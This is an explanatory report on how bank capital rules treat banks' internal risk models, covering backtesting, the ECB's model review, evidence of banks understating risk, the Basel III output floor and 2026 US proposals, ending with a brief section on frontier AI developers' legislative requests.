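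Congress had already gone further in 2010 with the Collins Amendment, a provision of the Dodd-Frank Act that made the capital requirements for banks generally a permanent minimum for the largest banks. These banks must now meet the minimum capital ratios under both the standardised approach and their own models. For the buffers that regulators require on top of the minimum, the lower of the two ratios counts. For example, a bank with $65 billion of capital might have risk-weighted assets of $650 billion under the standardised approach and $500 billion under its own models. Its ratios would be 10% and 13%, and regulators would use the 10%.

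An internal model could therefore still raise an American bank's capital requirement, but could no longer reduce it below the standardised one. By 2017 the Federal Reserve had allowed the American subsidiaries of three foreign banks (HSBC, MUFG and TD) to opt out of using the models. Because the models could not save them any capital, these subsidiaries had little reason to pay for the systems. Only foreign-owned groups had this option, so nobody knows how many American banks would have taken it.

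### The traffic light test for trading models

Supervisors test trading models by backtesting, which means comparing each day's forecast with the next day's result. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the method. The bank calculates a one-day VaR at the 99% level, instead of the ten-day VaR used in the capital charge, because its holdings change too much over ten days for a fair comparison. A day when the loss exceeds the VaR is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over the past year, or about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three.

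The number of exceptions puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and the zone sets the multiplier the bank applies to its average VaR. The last two columns give the chance of at least that many exceptions, first for an accurate model and then for one whose VaR covers only 97% of days.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | Accurate model | 97% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | – | – |
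| Yellow | 5 | 3.40 | 10.8% | 87.2% |
| Yellow | 6 | 3.50 | 4.1% | 76.3% |
| Yellow | 7 | 3.65 | 1.4% | 62.5% |
| Yellow | 8 | 3.75 | 0.4% | 47.6% |
| Yellow | 9 | 3.85 | 0.1% | 33.7% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | under 0.1% | 22.1% |

The Committee chose the increases in the multiplier to bring a faulty model roughly back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If trading results follow a bell curve, the 99% loss is about 1.14 times the 98% loss, so the multiplier rises from 3 to about 3.4.

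Suppose a bank's ten-day VaR has averaged £10 million, which normally means a charge of £30 million. If it has had seven exceptions in the past year, its multiplier rises to 3.65 and its charge to £36.5 million, unless it can show its model is sound. The bank investigates the seven days. If a foreign office was reporting its positions incorrectly, the increase applies and the supervisor may order repairs. If markets suddenly became more volatile in a way that nearly every model missed, the supervisor may waive the increase. With three more exceptions, the model would be in the red zone and the charge would rise to £40 million almost automatically.

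The test is much better at catching bad models than mediocre ones. A model that covers 98% of days instead of 99% produces twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The Basel Committee acknowledged that no single pass mark could clear nearly all accurate models and catch nearly all inaccurate ones, so it used three zones. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses, although a supervisor can consider it when a model is in the yellow zone.

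The penalty was also too small to deter a bank from severely understating its risk. If the bank in the example reported half its true VaR, it would have about 30 exceptions a year, assuming its daily gains and losses followed a bell curve, which would put it well into the red zone. But its capital requirement would be four times £5 million, or £20 million, still well below the £30 million required if it reported its true VaR. To deter this, the supervisor had to be willing to order changes or withdraw permission. The Basel Committee's later rules keep the same zones, with a multiplier that starts at 1.5 and rises to at most 2, so the largest increase is still a third.

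### The American parallel runs

American supervisors started examining banks' rating systems before Basel II was final. According to The Global Treasurer's *The New Basel Accord and US Implementation*, teams visited the likely applicants and found that they had made strong progress but needed to define rating categories more clearly and had difficulty collecting data on losses. The agencies also had to train their own staff to judge the models.

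The Federal Reserve (2004) planned for banks to begin a year of parallel running in January 2007 and for the new rules to take full effect in January 2008. The first eight banking groups did not finish their parallel runs until February 2014, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies permit certain banking organizations to begin using advanced approaches framework* (2014), and began using the new method that spring. Bank of America and Wells Fargo, two of the country's four largest banks, were not among the eight.

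The models weren't the only reason for the delay of more than six years. Regulators had postponed Basel II after the QIS-4 results, and they rewrote the capital rules after the financial crisis. Banks also had less reason to press for permission by 2014, because the Collins Amendment had removed most of what they could gain from it. Still, four quarters was only a minimum, and permission was not a formality. In the Federal Register's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2015), regulators clarified parts of the model rules in response to what they had seen during the parallel runs.

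### What the ECB found

The most thorough check on approved models came from the ECB, which began its Targeted Review of Internal Models in 2016 and reported the results in April 2021. Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks, recorded more than 5,800 faults and rated about 30% of them as severe. Severe faults were most common in the models of credit losses.

| Models reviewed | Investigations with at least one severe finding |
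|---|---|
| PD, household and small business loans | 67% |
| LGD, household and small business loans | 95% |
| PD and LGD, larger companies and financial institutions | 96% |
| VaR methods, trading | about 60% |

Some of the errors were simple. In one ECB illustration, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5% to 2.3%. The rules require the average of the seven yearly rates, which is 3.1%. Several banks instead divided their total defaults by the sum of the yearly numbers of borrowers. In the illustration, this gives 2.7%, because the later years have more borrowers and lower default rates. Under the IRB formula, an error of that size lowers the capital requirement on a typical company loan by about 3%.

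The choice of years could matter more. In another illustration, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005–17 but only 0.8% over 2013–17. The shorter period meets the five-year minimum but leaves out the financial crisis. The ECB told banks to change such a choice if they couldn't justify it.

The ECB concluded that banks could continue to use their models, but 74% of its 253 decisions contained at least one limitation. Where it doubted a bank's estimates of loss given default in general, it often required the bank to use at least the fixed values of the foundation approach. In a few cases it also doubted the estimates of the probability of default, and required at least the result of the standardised approach. For trading models, it added an average of 0.63 to the value-at-risk multiplier to reflect their overall quality, although eight of the 30 banks ended up with a lower multiplier than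 before. Some banks withdrew requests for model changes when they realised the new models would fail, and others asked to return to simpler methods.

The limitations, together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, raised risk-weighted assets for the models concerned by an estimated 12%, or about €275 billion. At 8%, that added roughly €22 billion to required capital. Some limitations addressed uncertain estimates or weak risk management rather than underestimated risk, so the ECB (2021) oversimplified when it explained the increase in its press release by saying that banks "held more risks than they previously estimated". The 12% also does not measure the error in the average model, because the ECB chose credit models partly because they were large or seemed to perform badly. But the estimate leaves out improvements that banks made before the inspectors arrived and most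 of the corrections they still had to make.

Supervisors could evidently correct models on a large scale, even at the biggest banks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry controlled its supervisors. But the review began almost a decade after European supervisors granted the first IRB permissions. The ECB attributes some of the findings to differences in how national supervisors had understood the rules, and to guidance issued after they approved the models. Those findings are therefore not all mistakes that the original supervisors should have caught, although an arithmetical error in a default rate is harder to excuse.

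National supervisors may have been lenient with their own countries' banks. That would fit the evidence from Haselmann and colleagues that regulators tend to side with their largest bank. National supervisors may also have lacked the staff, or the chance to compare similar models across countries, and the ECB had both. The ECB's review took more than four years and was the largest project its supervisors had undertaken, but there were too many approved credit models to inspect them all.

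## Did banks' models understate risk once they were approved?

In Germany, approved models did understate risk. In every year from 2008 to 2012, companies whose loans came under these models defaulted more often than their banks had predicted. Researchers have rarely been able to compare forecasts with defaults this directly in other countries, but several have found that banks short of capital reported less risk than others. The Basel Committee's tests found large differences between some banks, but also found that predicted defaults on household and small-business loans matched actual defaults reasonably well.

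### Predicted and actual defaults

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, only 45 adopted the IRB approach, all of them large. Supervisors approved a bank's models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the bank had some loans under the IRB approach and others still under the standardised approach. The bank reported a PD for both kinds of loan, but only the PDs of the IRB loans affected its capital requirement. If banks had simply forecast poorly or been surprised by the recession, both sets of PDs should have been too low.

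Banks understated the probability of default (PD) only for loans where it affected capital, which were those under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. They estimated an average PD of 1.8% for IRB loans and 2.6% for the rest. Each year between 2.1% and 3.0% of the IRB loans defaulted, compared with 1.9% to 2.6% of the others. The understatement continued after 2009, when the German economy was recovering.

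Many companies borrow from more than one bank, which allowed a stricter comparison. For the same company in the same year, PDs were 22–29% lower for loans under the IRB approach than for other loans. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting a 22–29% error would raise the capital requirement from 5.2% to about 6% of an unsecured loan.

The models understated risk most for the borrowers that banks rated safest. Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans into four equal groups by reported PD, then recalculated the capital requirements using actual default rates.

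| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital on €100 million unsecured, using reported PD | Capital using actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.9 million | €6.1 million |
| 0.1–0.4% | 4.5 | €3.9 million | €7.8 million |
| 0.4–1.1% | 2.7 | €6.7 million | €9.4 million |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.5 million | €14.3 million |

By this estimate, the banks needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than their models required. The safest group accounted for €24.4 billion of it.

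Honest, random errors in the PDs would explain some of the gap in the top row, because sorting loans by PD tends to put underestimates in the lowest group. But it should also put overestimates in the highest group, and even there more borrowers defaulted than the banks had predicted.

Estimates for smaller loans seem to have been more accurate. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) covers household and small-business lending at 35 large banks. Averaged across the banks, estimated default rates matched actual ones reasonably well. Individual banks' estimates were often much less accurate, partly because local conditions differed. Estimates of losses after default were also less accurate. The Committee found that some estimates lacked good evidence and that some banks had used data from unrelated kinds of lending. The default estimates may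 have been better simply because banks have more data on household defaults, which are far more common than defaults by large companies.

### Mistake or strategy?

Behn and colleagues think the German banks used their discretion to lower their capital requirements. Their best evidence is the interest rates the banks charged, which the researchers worked out from repayment records for a smaller set of loans. Rates averaged 8.8% on IRB loans and 7.9% on the rest, and the difference remained when the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its own low estimates of default risk would have had little reason to charge more.

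A less damning explanation is the "winner's curse". Suppose three banks compete to lend to a company and put its PD at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%. The most optimistic bank can offer the best terms, so it wins the loan and reports 0.3% to the supervisor. All three banks may have been honest. The study also found that the understatement was larger for IRB loans made in the year after Basel II began than for those made in the year before, which would fit this explanation. The interest rates don't fit it, though, because a bank that won business through optimism should have charged less.

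PDs on existing loans did not change significantly after those loans moved to the IRB approach. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks instead understated the risk of new borrowers by leaving out unfavourable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's management. Supervisors will find such omissions hard to notice, even when they have approved the model itself.

Risk weights were lower and losses higher under the advanced approach, where banks estimated more for themselves, than under the foundation approach. This is evidence against another explanation banks could give, which is that the rules were too rigid. Supervisors expected banks to stick to their approved models and might object if they overrode the results too often. If that were the cause, banks with more discretion should have done better. The evidence is weak, however, because the difference tended to disappear in the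 study's stricter statistical tests.

The study doesn't show whether supervisors missed the understatement or tolerated it. Capture would explain their inaction, but so could a lack of evidence. Supervisors examined models one at a time, often with too few defaults in each to prove a bias, and they had no data on the interest rates. The researchers could see the pattern because they had data on five years of loans from all 45 banks.

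### Banks short of capital

If banks lower their risk estimates to save capital, those with the least capital should do it most. Behn and colleagues found this pattern in Germany. IRB banks with lower capital ratios reported lower probabilities of default than better-capitalized banks did for the same company in the same year. Banks with the highest capital ratios did not understate defaults on average.

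Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, looked for the same pattern in 115 banks across 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. All the banks received approval for the IRB approach during that time. Before approval, risk-weighted assets averaged 51.5% of total assets. Approval lowered this by 2.9 percentage points, enough to raise the average bank's capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital.

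The average fall amounts to about 6% of risk-weighted assets, which isn't suspicious in itself because it is close to the reduction that the Committee's QIS-5 study had projected for large banks. The differences between banks are more suspicious. Risk weights fell more at banks with little capital and in countries where one supervisor had many IRB banks to watch, and less in countries with strong external audit. Banks that later failed or needed a rescue usually reported rising risk beforehand, but those with approved models and little capital reported falling risk.

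Some banks may really have moved into safer loans. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for the types of loan each bank made, they had only 148 observations left, and the average effect of approval was no longer statistically significant. The difference between weak and strong banks remained.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, avoided this problem by comparing different banks' estimates for the same loan. Banks in the United States often share large loans through syndicates, and regulators collect each bank's PD. The study covered 15 banks and almost 15,000 loans between 2010 and 2013. The lowest bank's PDs were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and the highest bank's were 69% above it.

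Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities of default (PDs). A bank with a capital ratio one percentage point lower tended to report a PD about 0.07 percentage points lower, relative to the other banks in the syndicate. The link was stronger for large loans and for private companies, about which outsiders know less. Low-capital banks' PDs also explained less of the interest they charged, which suggests that these banks priced loans using information they left out of their PDs.

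The study compares banks' estimates of default probability with one another, not with actual defaults, so the banks with high estimates may have been the ones in error. The American banks in the sample were also still in their parallel runs, though they already had reason to develop methods that would produce low requirements later. On one of the study's two measures of capital shortage, however, the result was statistically significant only for foreign banks.

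### Trading models under pressure

Trading models are easier to check, because a bank learns every day whether its loss exceeded its VaR. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted the days when losses did, called exceptions, at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so it should still have only about 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

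| Period | Average exceptions per bank per quarter |
|---|---|
| 2002–06 | 0.09 |
| 2007–09 | 1.52 |
| 2010–13 | 0.15 |

The models overstated risk in calm years and understated it in the crisis. In UBS's worst quarter, its trading losses exceeded its model's value-at-risk estimate on 25 days. Ten such days in a year are enough to put a bank in the red zone of the Basel Committee's test.

The crisis took almost everyone by surprise, so Begley and colleagues controlled for anything that affected all banks in a given quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions the next quarter; the average was 0.54 per quarter. Its reported VaR also responded less to past swings in the stock market when it had less capital, as one would expect if the bank was choosing its volatility assumptions to keep VaR down.

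They also compared banks just above and just below the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with five exceptions in the past year is already in the yellow zone, so it has less to lose from another exception than a bank with four. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just below it. A faulty model could also produce many exceptions in both periods, but the researchers argue that model quality is unlikely to differ sharply between banks with four exceptions and banks with five.

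JPMorgan Chase's "London Whale" losses show how much the choice of model can matter. The "whale" was Bruno Iksil, a trader whose positions in credit derivatives had grown large enough to move the market. In January 2012 his unit, the Chief Investment Office, was exceeding its VaR limits. It then switched to a new model that roughly halved its reported VaR. The trades lost about $6.2 billion that year. JPMorgan later found that staff had been running the model through spreadsheets, and that a formula error had lowered its volatility estimates. The error was apparently an accident, but the unit had little reason to look for it while the new figures kept it within its limits.

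### How much of the variation is a problem?

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) found that most of the variation in average risk weights among more than 100 large banks came from differences in their assets, which risk weights are meant to reflect. To isolate the remaining variation, the Committee had 32 banks rate the same governments, banks and companies.

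The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. With identical loans and a benchmark capital ratio of 10%, a few outliers could report ratios as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although most banks fell within a narrower range. The borrowers in the test seldom default, so the banks had little data to show whose estimates were right.

Similarly, the German study found that the IRB models predicted which borrowers would default better than the models for standardised loans did, even though the IRB models' PDs were too low overall. The banks could fairly claim to know more about their borrowers than a single 100% risk weight could reflect. But the IRB formula uses the PD itself, not the ranking, so a bank that ranks its borrowers perfectly can still have too little capital.

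Banks can also disagree honestly about risk. In an earlier study for the Federal Reserve, Firestone and Rezende compared nine banks' estimates of the probability of default on shared loans. The estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues trace such differences to banks' models, incentives and private information. They also find that borrowers pay more interest on loans that banks disagree about more, which suggests that lenders treat at least some of the disagreement as real uncertainty.

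Simpler rules can be manipulated too, as banks' use of securitisation under the 1988 Accord had shown. Even a leverage ratio depends on the values that banks put on their assets, and Mariathasan and Merrouche cite evidence from Huizinga and Laeven that banks overvalued mortgage securities and similar assets. An earlier version of their paper, also called *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights*, compared the leverage ratio with the risk-weighted capital ratio as predictors of bank failure in 2007–10. For banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio did better when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio did better when it was high. Risk weights evidently contained useful information, but they were less reliable when the risk of a crisis was high, which is when capital matters most.

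Most of these studies cover the first years of the IRB approach. At Europe's 50 largest banking groups, average risk weights fell between 2008 and 2014 while credit risk rose in most countries, according to VoxEU, an economics website. Supervisors have since corrected many models, most thoroughly in the ECB's review. The European Banking Authority (EBA) compares EU banks' models every year. In its 2024 exercise, it found little change in the variation of credit risk weights, according to Hungary's central bank (Magyar Nemzeti Bank, 2025). In the 2025 exercise, it found that PDs had become less variable in recent years but saw no clear trend in LGDs (EBA, 2026). More models now complied fully with its guidelines, though a significant number still needed major changes.

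This is progress on consistency, which is easier to measure than accuracy. If every bank halved its estimates of the probability of default, the estimates would agree as well as before, but all the banks would have too little capital.

### Did Basel II cause the 2008 crisis?

The dates make it unlikely that approved credit models caused the crisis. Banks in the European Union could use the foundation IRB approach from 2007 and the advanced approach from 2008, and transitional floors limited how far their capital requirements could fall. The first American banks did not start until 2014. Between 2004 and 2007, lenders made most of the American mortgages at the root of the crisis, while the 1988 Accord still governed American banks' capital requirements for credit risk.

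The IRB approach can be blamed only if banks acted in anticipation of it. They knew from June 2004 that the safest securitised loans would carry a risk weight of only 7%, and they may have bought such securities early or planned to run with less capital. This is plausible but hard to document, since banks still had to meet the old requirement. There is little sign of it in German company lending, where Behn and colleagues found that lending by the future IRB banks and by other banks grew at similar rates before 2007 and diverged only afterwards. However, their data don't cover mortgage securities, for which the new rules offered much larger capital savings.

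In late June 2007 the Financial Services Authority approved Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, for the IRB approach. The bank expected the approval to leave it with surplus capital, so in July it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England, and depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The government nationalised it in February 2008.

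Other banks may have reasoned the same way, since Mariathasan and Merrouche found that weakly capitalised banks raised their dividends relatively more after approval. But Northern Rock cancelled the dividend before paying it, so the increase did not weaken the bank. It failed because it relied on short-term borrowing and securitisation to fund long-term mortgages, and the markets for both froze in August 2007. More capital might have reassured its lenders, but it would not have replaced the missing funding.

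The large investment banks were a partial exception to the American timetable. In 2004 their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, began letting them calculate their capital with their own models under rules based on Basel II. Bear Stearns still met its capital requirement when it ran out of funding in March 2008. This suggests that the requirement was a poor guide to the bank's safety, but it is weaker evidence that the new rules caused the failure.

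The case against internal models is stronger for trading. Begley and colleagues calculate that in 2008 the capital charge based on VaR averaged only 4.1% of core capital at the banks in their sample. From 2007 to 2009, losses exceeded VaR almost two and a half times as often as they should have. Some of the largest banks held mortgage securities in their trading books, and their models had largely failed to show how far the prices could fall. The rules that allowed those models date from 1996, before Basel II, so critics are mostly wrong to blame Basel II for this.

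## How did banks defend their models against the output floor?

Supervisors need years to correct banks' models one at a time. The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in December 2017 as part of Basel III, instead limits how much all of a bank's models together can reduce its capital requirement. A bank's risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5% of the amount calculated under the standardised approaches.

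Suppose a bank has £100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standardised approaches and £55 billion under its own models. Under the output floor, it must use £72.5 billion. At 8%, its capital requirement rises by about a third, from £4.4 billion to £5.8 billion. Using its models now reduces the requirement by 27.5% compared with the standardised approaches, instead of 45%. If its models gave £80 billion, the floor would not affect it.

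Once the floor determines a bank's capital requirement, small changes in the bank's own risk estimates no longer affect that requirement. For example, two £100 million loans to unrated companies would both have a standardised risk weight of 100%, whatever the bank's own estimates of their risk.

| PD | Capital under the IRB formula | Capital at a bank bound by the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | £3.96 million | £5.8 million |
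| 1.3% | £8.08 million | £5.8 million |

When the output floor sets a bank's capital requirement, the bank can't reduce that requirement by lowering its estimates of borrowers' probability of default, so it has no reason to understate them. But it also saves no capital by lending to a safer company instead of a riskier one, and this was the industry's best argument against the floor.

### From the first proposal to the compromise, 2014–2017

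In December 2014 the Committee consulted on a floor to replace Basel II's transitional one, which still referred to the 1988 Accord. In March 2016 it went further and proposed to ban internal models for loans to banks, other financial institutions and the largest companies. Banks have little default data on such borrowers. The Committee also proposed minimum values for the estimates that banks could still make, and suggested a floor between 60% and 90%.

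GlobalCapital's opinion column *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone* argued that a floor near the top of that range would make it pointless to maintain the models. It reported Credit Suisse's estimate that even a 70% floor could take two percentage points off the bank's capital ratio.

The IIF answered with an 83-page letter dated 3 June 2016. According to Treasury & Risk, the IIF asked the Committee to give banks more leeway in assessing borrowers, particularly large companies. It warned that the limits would have a "material impact" on lending, and that weakening the link between capital and risk could make credit scarcer and more expensive when many economies still depended on banks for funding. The IIF had argued for linking capital to risk since 1997. Its warning about the economy carried more weight in 2016, when growth in Europe was weak.

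European supervisors resisted too. Haselmann and colleagues point out that removing internal models would mainly hurt the largest banks and would not affect small banks on the standardised approach. They also document a reversal by Andreas Dombret, who headed banking supervision at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. In October 2015 he called output floors "a reasonable approach" because they kept the complexity of risk-based rules in check. In November 2016 he named preserving internal credit risk models and "not introducing an output floor" as Germany's two aims for the coming negotiations.

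Haselmann and colleagues think German regulators changed their position to protect the country's largest bank from a capital shortfall. A more charitable explanation is that they were reacting to the Committee's March 2016 proposals, published between the two speeches. A supervisor could reasonably support a floor in principle and object to a high one combined with a ban on some models. But Dombret opposed any floor, and the rules had not become simpler in the meantime.

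The Committee postponed a January 2017 meeting at which its governing body was to approve the package. The agreement came eleven months later.

| | Proposal of March 2016 | Agreement of December 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to banks and other financial institutions | No internal models | Foundation IRB approach |
| Loans to the largest companies | No internal models | Foundation IRB approach |
| Output floor | 60–90% | 72.5% |

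Banks could therefore still estimate the PD of these borrowers, but no longer the LGD or EAD. Losing LGD mattered because the requirement is proportional to it. Germany eventually accepted the floor, since the Committee decides by consensus. The result fits a wider pattern in Basel III. In *When Does Finance Win?*, Commain (2022) finds that financial firms won important concessions, but that regulators also adopted several demanding rules the firms had strongly opposed. Commain finds that lobbying succeeded when firms acted together and circumstances outside their control favoured them.

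### Were the arguments sound?

The table of two loans shows that the banks were right about risk sensitivity if their estimates were accurate. The floor raises capital requirements most for the loans that banks rate safest. In Germany, those were the loans on which banks had understated defaults by the largest factor, so part of the apparent loss of accuracy was a correction of those estimates. GlobalCapital's columnist replied that supervisors could already reject bad models and that the leverage ratio limited the damage from any they missed. But supervisors had approved the German models, and the leverage ratio is even less sensitive to risk than the standardised weights.

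The cost to borrowers is easier to estimate. For the safer loan in the table, the floor requires an extra £1.84 million of capital. If shareholders' money costs 12% and borrowing costs 3%, the extra cost is about £166,000 a year, which the bank could recover by raising the loan's interest rate by 0.17 percentage points. If the bank aims for a capital ratio of 13% instead of 8%, the rise is about 0.27 points. If Admati and colleagues are right about the cost of capital, the rise is less than 0.03 points at either ratio. Some companies would notice a rise of a quarter of a point, but it seems unlikely to slow a whole economy.

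Both sides could cite official impact studies. The Basel Committee's 2017 study found that the complete package would leave large banks' minimum requirements almost unchanged on average. In 2019 the European Banking Authority estimated an increase of about 24% for EU banks, though its later estimates were much lower. This difference explains why the resistance was European. It could reflect either safer loans at European banks or more optimistic models, because both would produce a large gap between modelled and standardised figures.

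European banks said that they held safer loans, above all mortgages. American banks sell many of their mortgages to government-backed companies, while European banks tend to keep theirs. If a bank makes only mortgages of about 70% of a home's value, its models might give a risk weight of 10%, while the standardised weight under Basel III is 30%. The floor would raise the bank's weight to almost 22% and more than double its capital requirement. Banks have a fairly good record of predicting household defaults, which supports their argument, but they were worse at predicting losses after a default. For mortgages, those losses depend heavily on how far house prices fall.

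Banks and their defenders also argued that capital relief rewards good risk management and that banks would stop investing in their models without it. The prediction has some support, since three foreign banks' American subsidiaries gave up their models after the Collins Amendment. But Basel II had allowed internal ratings partly on the grounds that banks already relied on them to run their business. If a bank gives up a model as soon as it no longer lowers the bank's capital requirement, the bank probably wasn't relying on it much for other purposes.

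The columnist had a better point about diversity. The Committee said it valued differences between banks' views of risk, but a single set of weights encourages all banks to prefer the same assets. Critics had feared that the models would lead to similar herding. A floor at 72.5% leaves some room for banks to differ, though less for those with the lowest modelled figures.

### Delays and exceptions in Europe

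The Committee planned to phase in the floor between 2022 and 2027, then postponed the start by a year because of the pandemic. The European Union began in January 2025. The EU timetable works as follows for the bank in the first example.

| Year | Floor | Risk-weighted assets the bank must use | Increase over its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | £55 billion | none |
| 2026 | 55% | £55 billion | none |
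| 2027 | 60% | £60 billion | 9% |
| 2028 | 65% | £65 billion | 18% |
| 2029 | 70% | £70 billion | 27% |
| 2030 | 72.5% | £72.5 billion | 32% |

EU law also lowers some of the standardised figures that banks use to calculate the floor. Until the end of 2032, a bank may give an unrated company a weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank's own estimate of the company's PD is no higher than 0.5%. For the safer loan in the earlier table, this lowers the floor from 72.5% to about 47%. The IRB formula gives 49%, so the floor doesn't raise the requirement for such loans. The bank's own estimate therefore affects how strictly the floor limits that estimate, which gives the bank a reason to keep its PDs at or below 0.5%. Member states may also allow much lower weights for the safest part of mortgages with a record of low losses.

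The European Commission has postponed the new rules for trading to January 2026 and then to January 2027, because it did not want EU banks to face them before American banks did. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gave a similar reason in January 2025 for moving the start of its whole package to January 2027. It kept 2030 as the date for the full floor, and later proposed giving banks until January 2028 to adopt the new trading models.

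### The United States drops credit models

American regulators went further than Basel III on credit risk. In July 2023 they proposed to replace internal models for credit and operational risk with standardised approaches (FDIC staff memorandum, 2023). They wanted large banks to measure risk more consistently. According to Banking Dive, the plan would also have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by 19%, which the regulators later offered to reduce to 9%. *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, attributes the plan's failure to opposition from Congress, the banks and members of the Federal Reserve's board.

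The regulators rescinded it in March 2026 and proposed a replacement that also removes the credit models. The largest banks would calculate one set of requirements instead of two, according to the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026). This time, total requirements would fall. The table combines the staff's figures in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) with a breakdown from the law firm Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026).

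| Change | Effect on the largest banks' common equity requirements |
|---|---|
| New risk-weight rules, without credit models | +1.4% |
| Lower surcharge for the most systemically important banks | −3.8% |
| Both together | −2.4% |
| Both, with planned changes to stress tests | −4.8% |

The 4.8% is worth about $42 billion. These figures show that regulators can choose between models and fixed weights separately from deciding how much capital to require. The 2023 and 2026 proposals both dropped credit models, but only the first would have raised requirements substantially. After the Collins Amendment, the large American banks had little reason to fight for the models themselves.

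Members of the Federal Reserve's board now make the industry's case about the cost of lending. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, said at the March meeting that excessive requirements on low-risk activities had restricted credit and pushed business towards less regulated lenders. Waller (2026) wrote in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller* that "Capital requirements are not free." When asked whether lower requirements would make bank failures more likely, the staff replied that they might, but by "an immaterial amount", and that capital would stay within the range estimated to be optimal in academic studies.

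Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 effort as Bowman's predecessor, cast the only vote against. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) put the total reduction for the most systemically important banks, including an earlier cut to the leverage ratio, at $60 billion, or 6% of their tier 1 requirements, and called it "unnecessary and unwise". He counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lowered requirements, and warned of a "race to the bottom" between countries. The staff answered that the proposal was broadly consistent with the Basel standards and stricter overall. The European delays give Barr's warning some support, since regulators there were already adjusting their timetables to the American one.

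The agencies proposed no start date (Debevoise, 2026). Banking and housing groups asked for a start date no earlier than 2028 (Wolak, 2026, *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*). The Federal Reserve scheduled its vote on the final rules for 10 December 2026 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*).

### Which models are still worth having?

Outside the United States, banks may still use credit models for most of their lending, within the new limits. Even the American proposal would leave banks some judgement. A company loan would have a risk weight of 65% if the bank judged the borrower to be investment grade, meaning unlikely to default, compared with 100% under the present standardised approach. At a capital requirement of 8%, that judgement would reduce the capital needed for a $100 million loan by $2.8 million. The agencies estimate that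 about 53% of the biggest banks' company lending would qualify, according to Jones Day.

Trading models are in more doubt under Basel III, because the floor applies to a bank's total. Suppose that £85 billion of a bank's £100 billion of standardised risk-weighted assets comes from lending and £15 billion from trading. If its credit models reduce the £85 billion to £55 billion, its total falls to £70 billion, already below the floor of £72.5 billion. A trading model that halved the other £15 billion would save the bank nothing, and the bank would still have to pay for the data, the staff and the supervisor's approval. *Risk.net*, a trade publication, reports in *FRTB internal models in fight for survival* that the floor has led large lenders to consider abandoning their own models for the standardised approaches.

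The American proposal would have the opposite effect on trading. It keeps internal models for trading but replaces VaR with the average loss beyond a threshold. It also omits the output floor and uses the standardised result as a cap. The table compares the two rules for an imaginary bank that only trades and has standardised risk-weighted assets of £10 billion.

| Result of the bank's model | Basel III | US proposal of March 2026 |
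|---|---|---|
| £5.5 billion | £7.25 billion | £5.5 billion |
| £12 billion | £12 billion | £10 billion |

The cap works in the opposite direction to the Collins Amendment, because a trading model could reduce a bank's requirement but not raise it above the standardised one. A bank would therefore have reason to seek approval for a model only if it expected a lower requirement as a result.

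## What have frontier AI developers asked lawmakers for?

Large banks spent more than two decades arguing about how far their own models should lower an existing capital requirement. Frontier AI developers started with no such requirement, so they have argued about whether lawmakers should create one and who should enforce it. Until 2026, the developers that supported legislation mostly wanted laws requiring them to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress to require outside checks, and Anthropic also asked it to let the government block dangerous models. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately, which was weaker in several respects than the company's public proposal.

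### SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety protocol and to be able to shut a model down. An early version would also have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in a letter that August that the federal government, rather than individual states, should regulate frontier AI. Meta objected that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, supported the bill.

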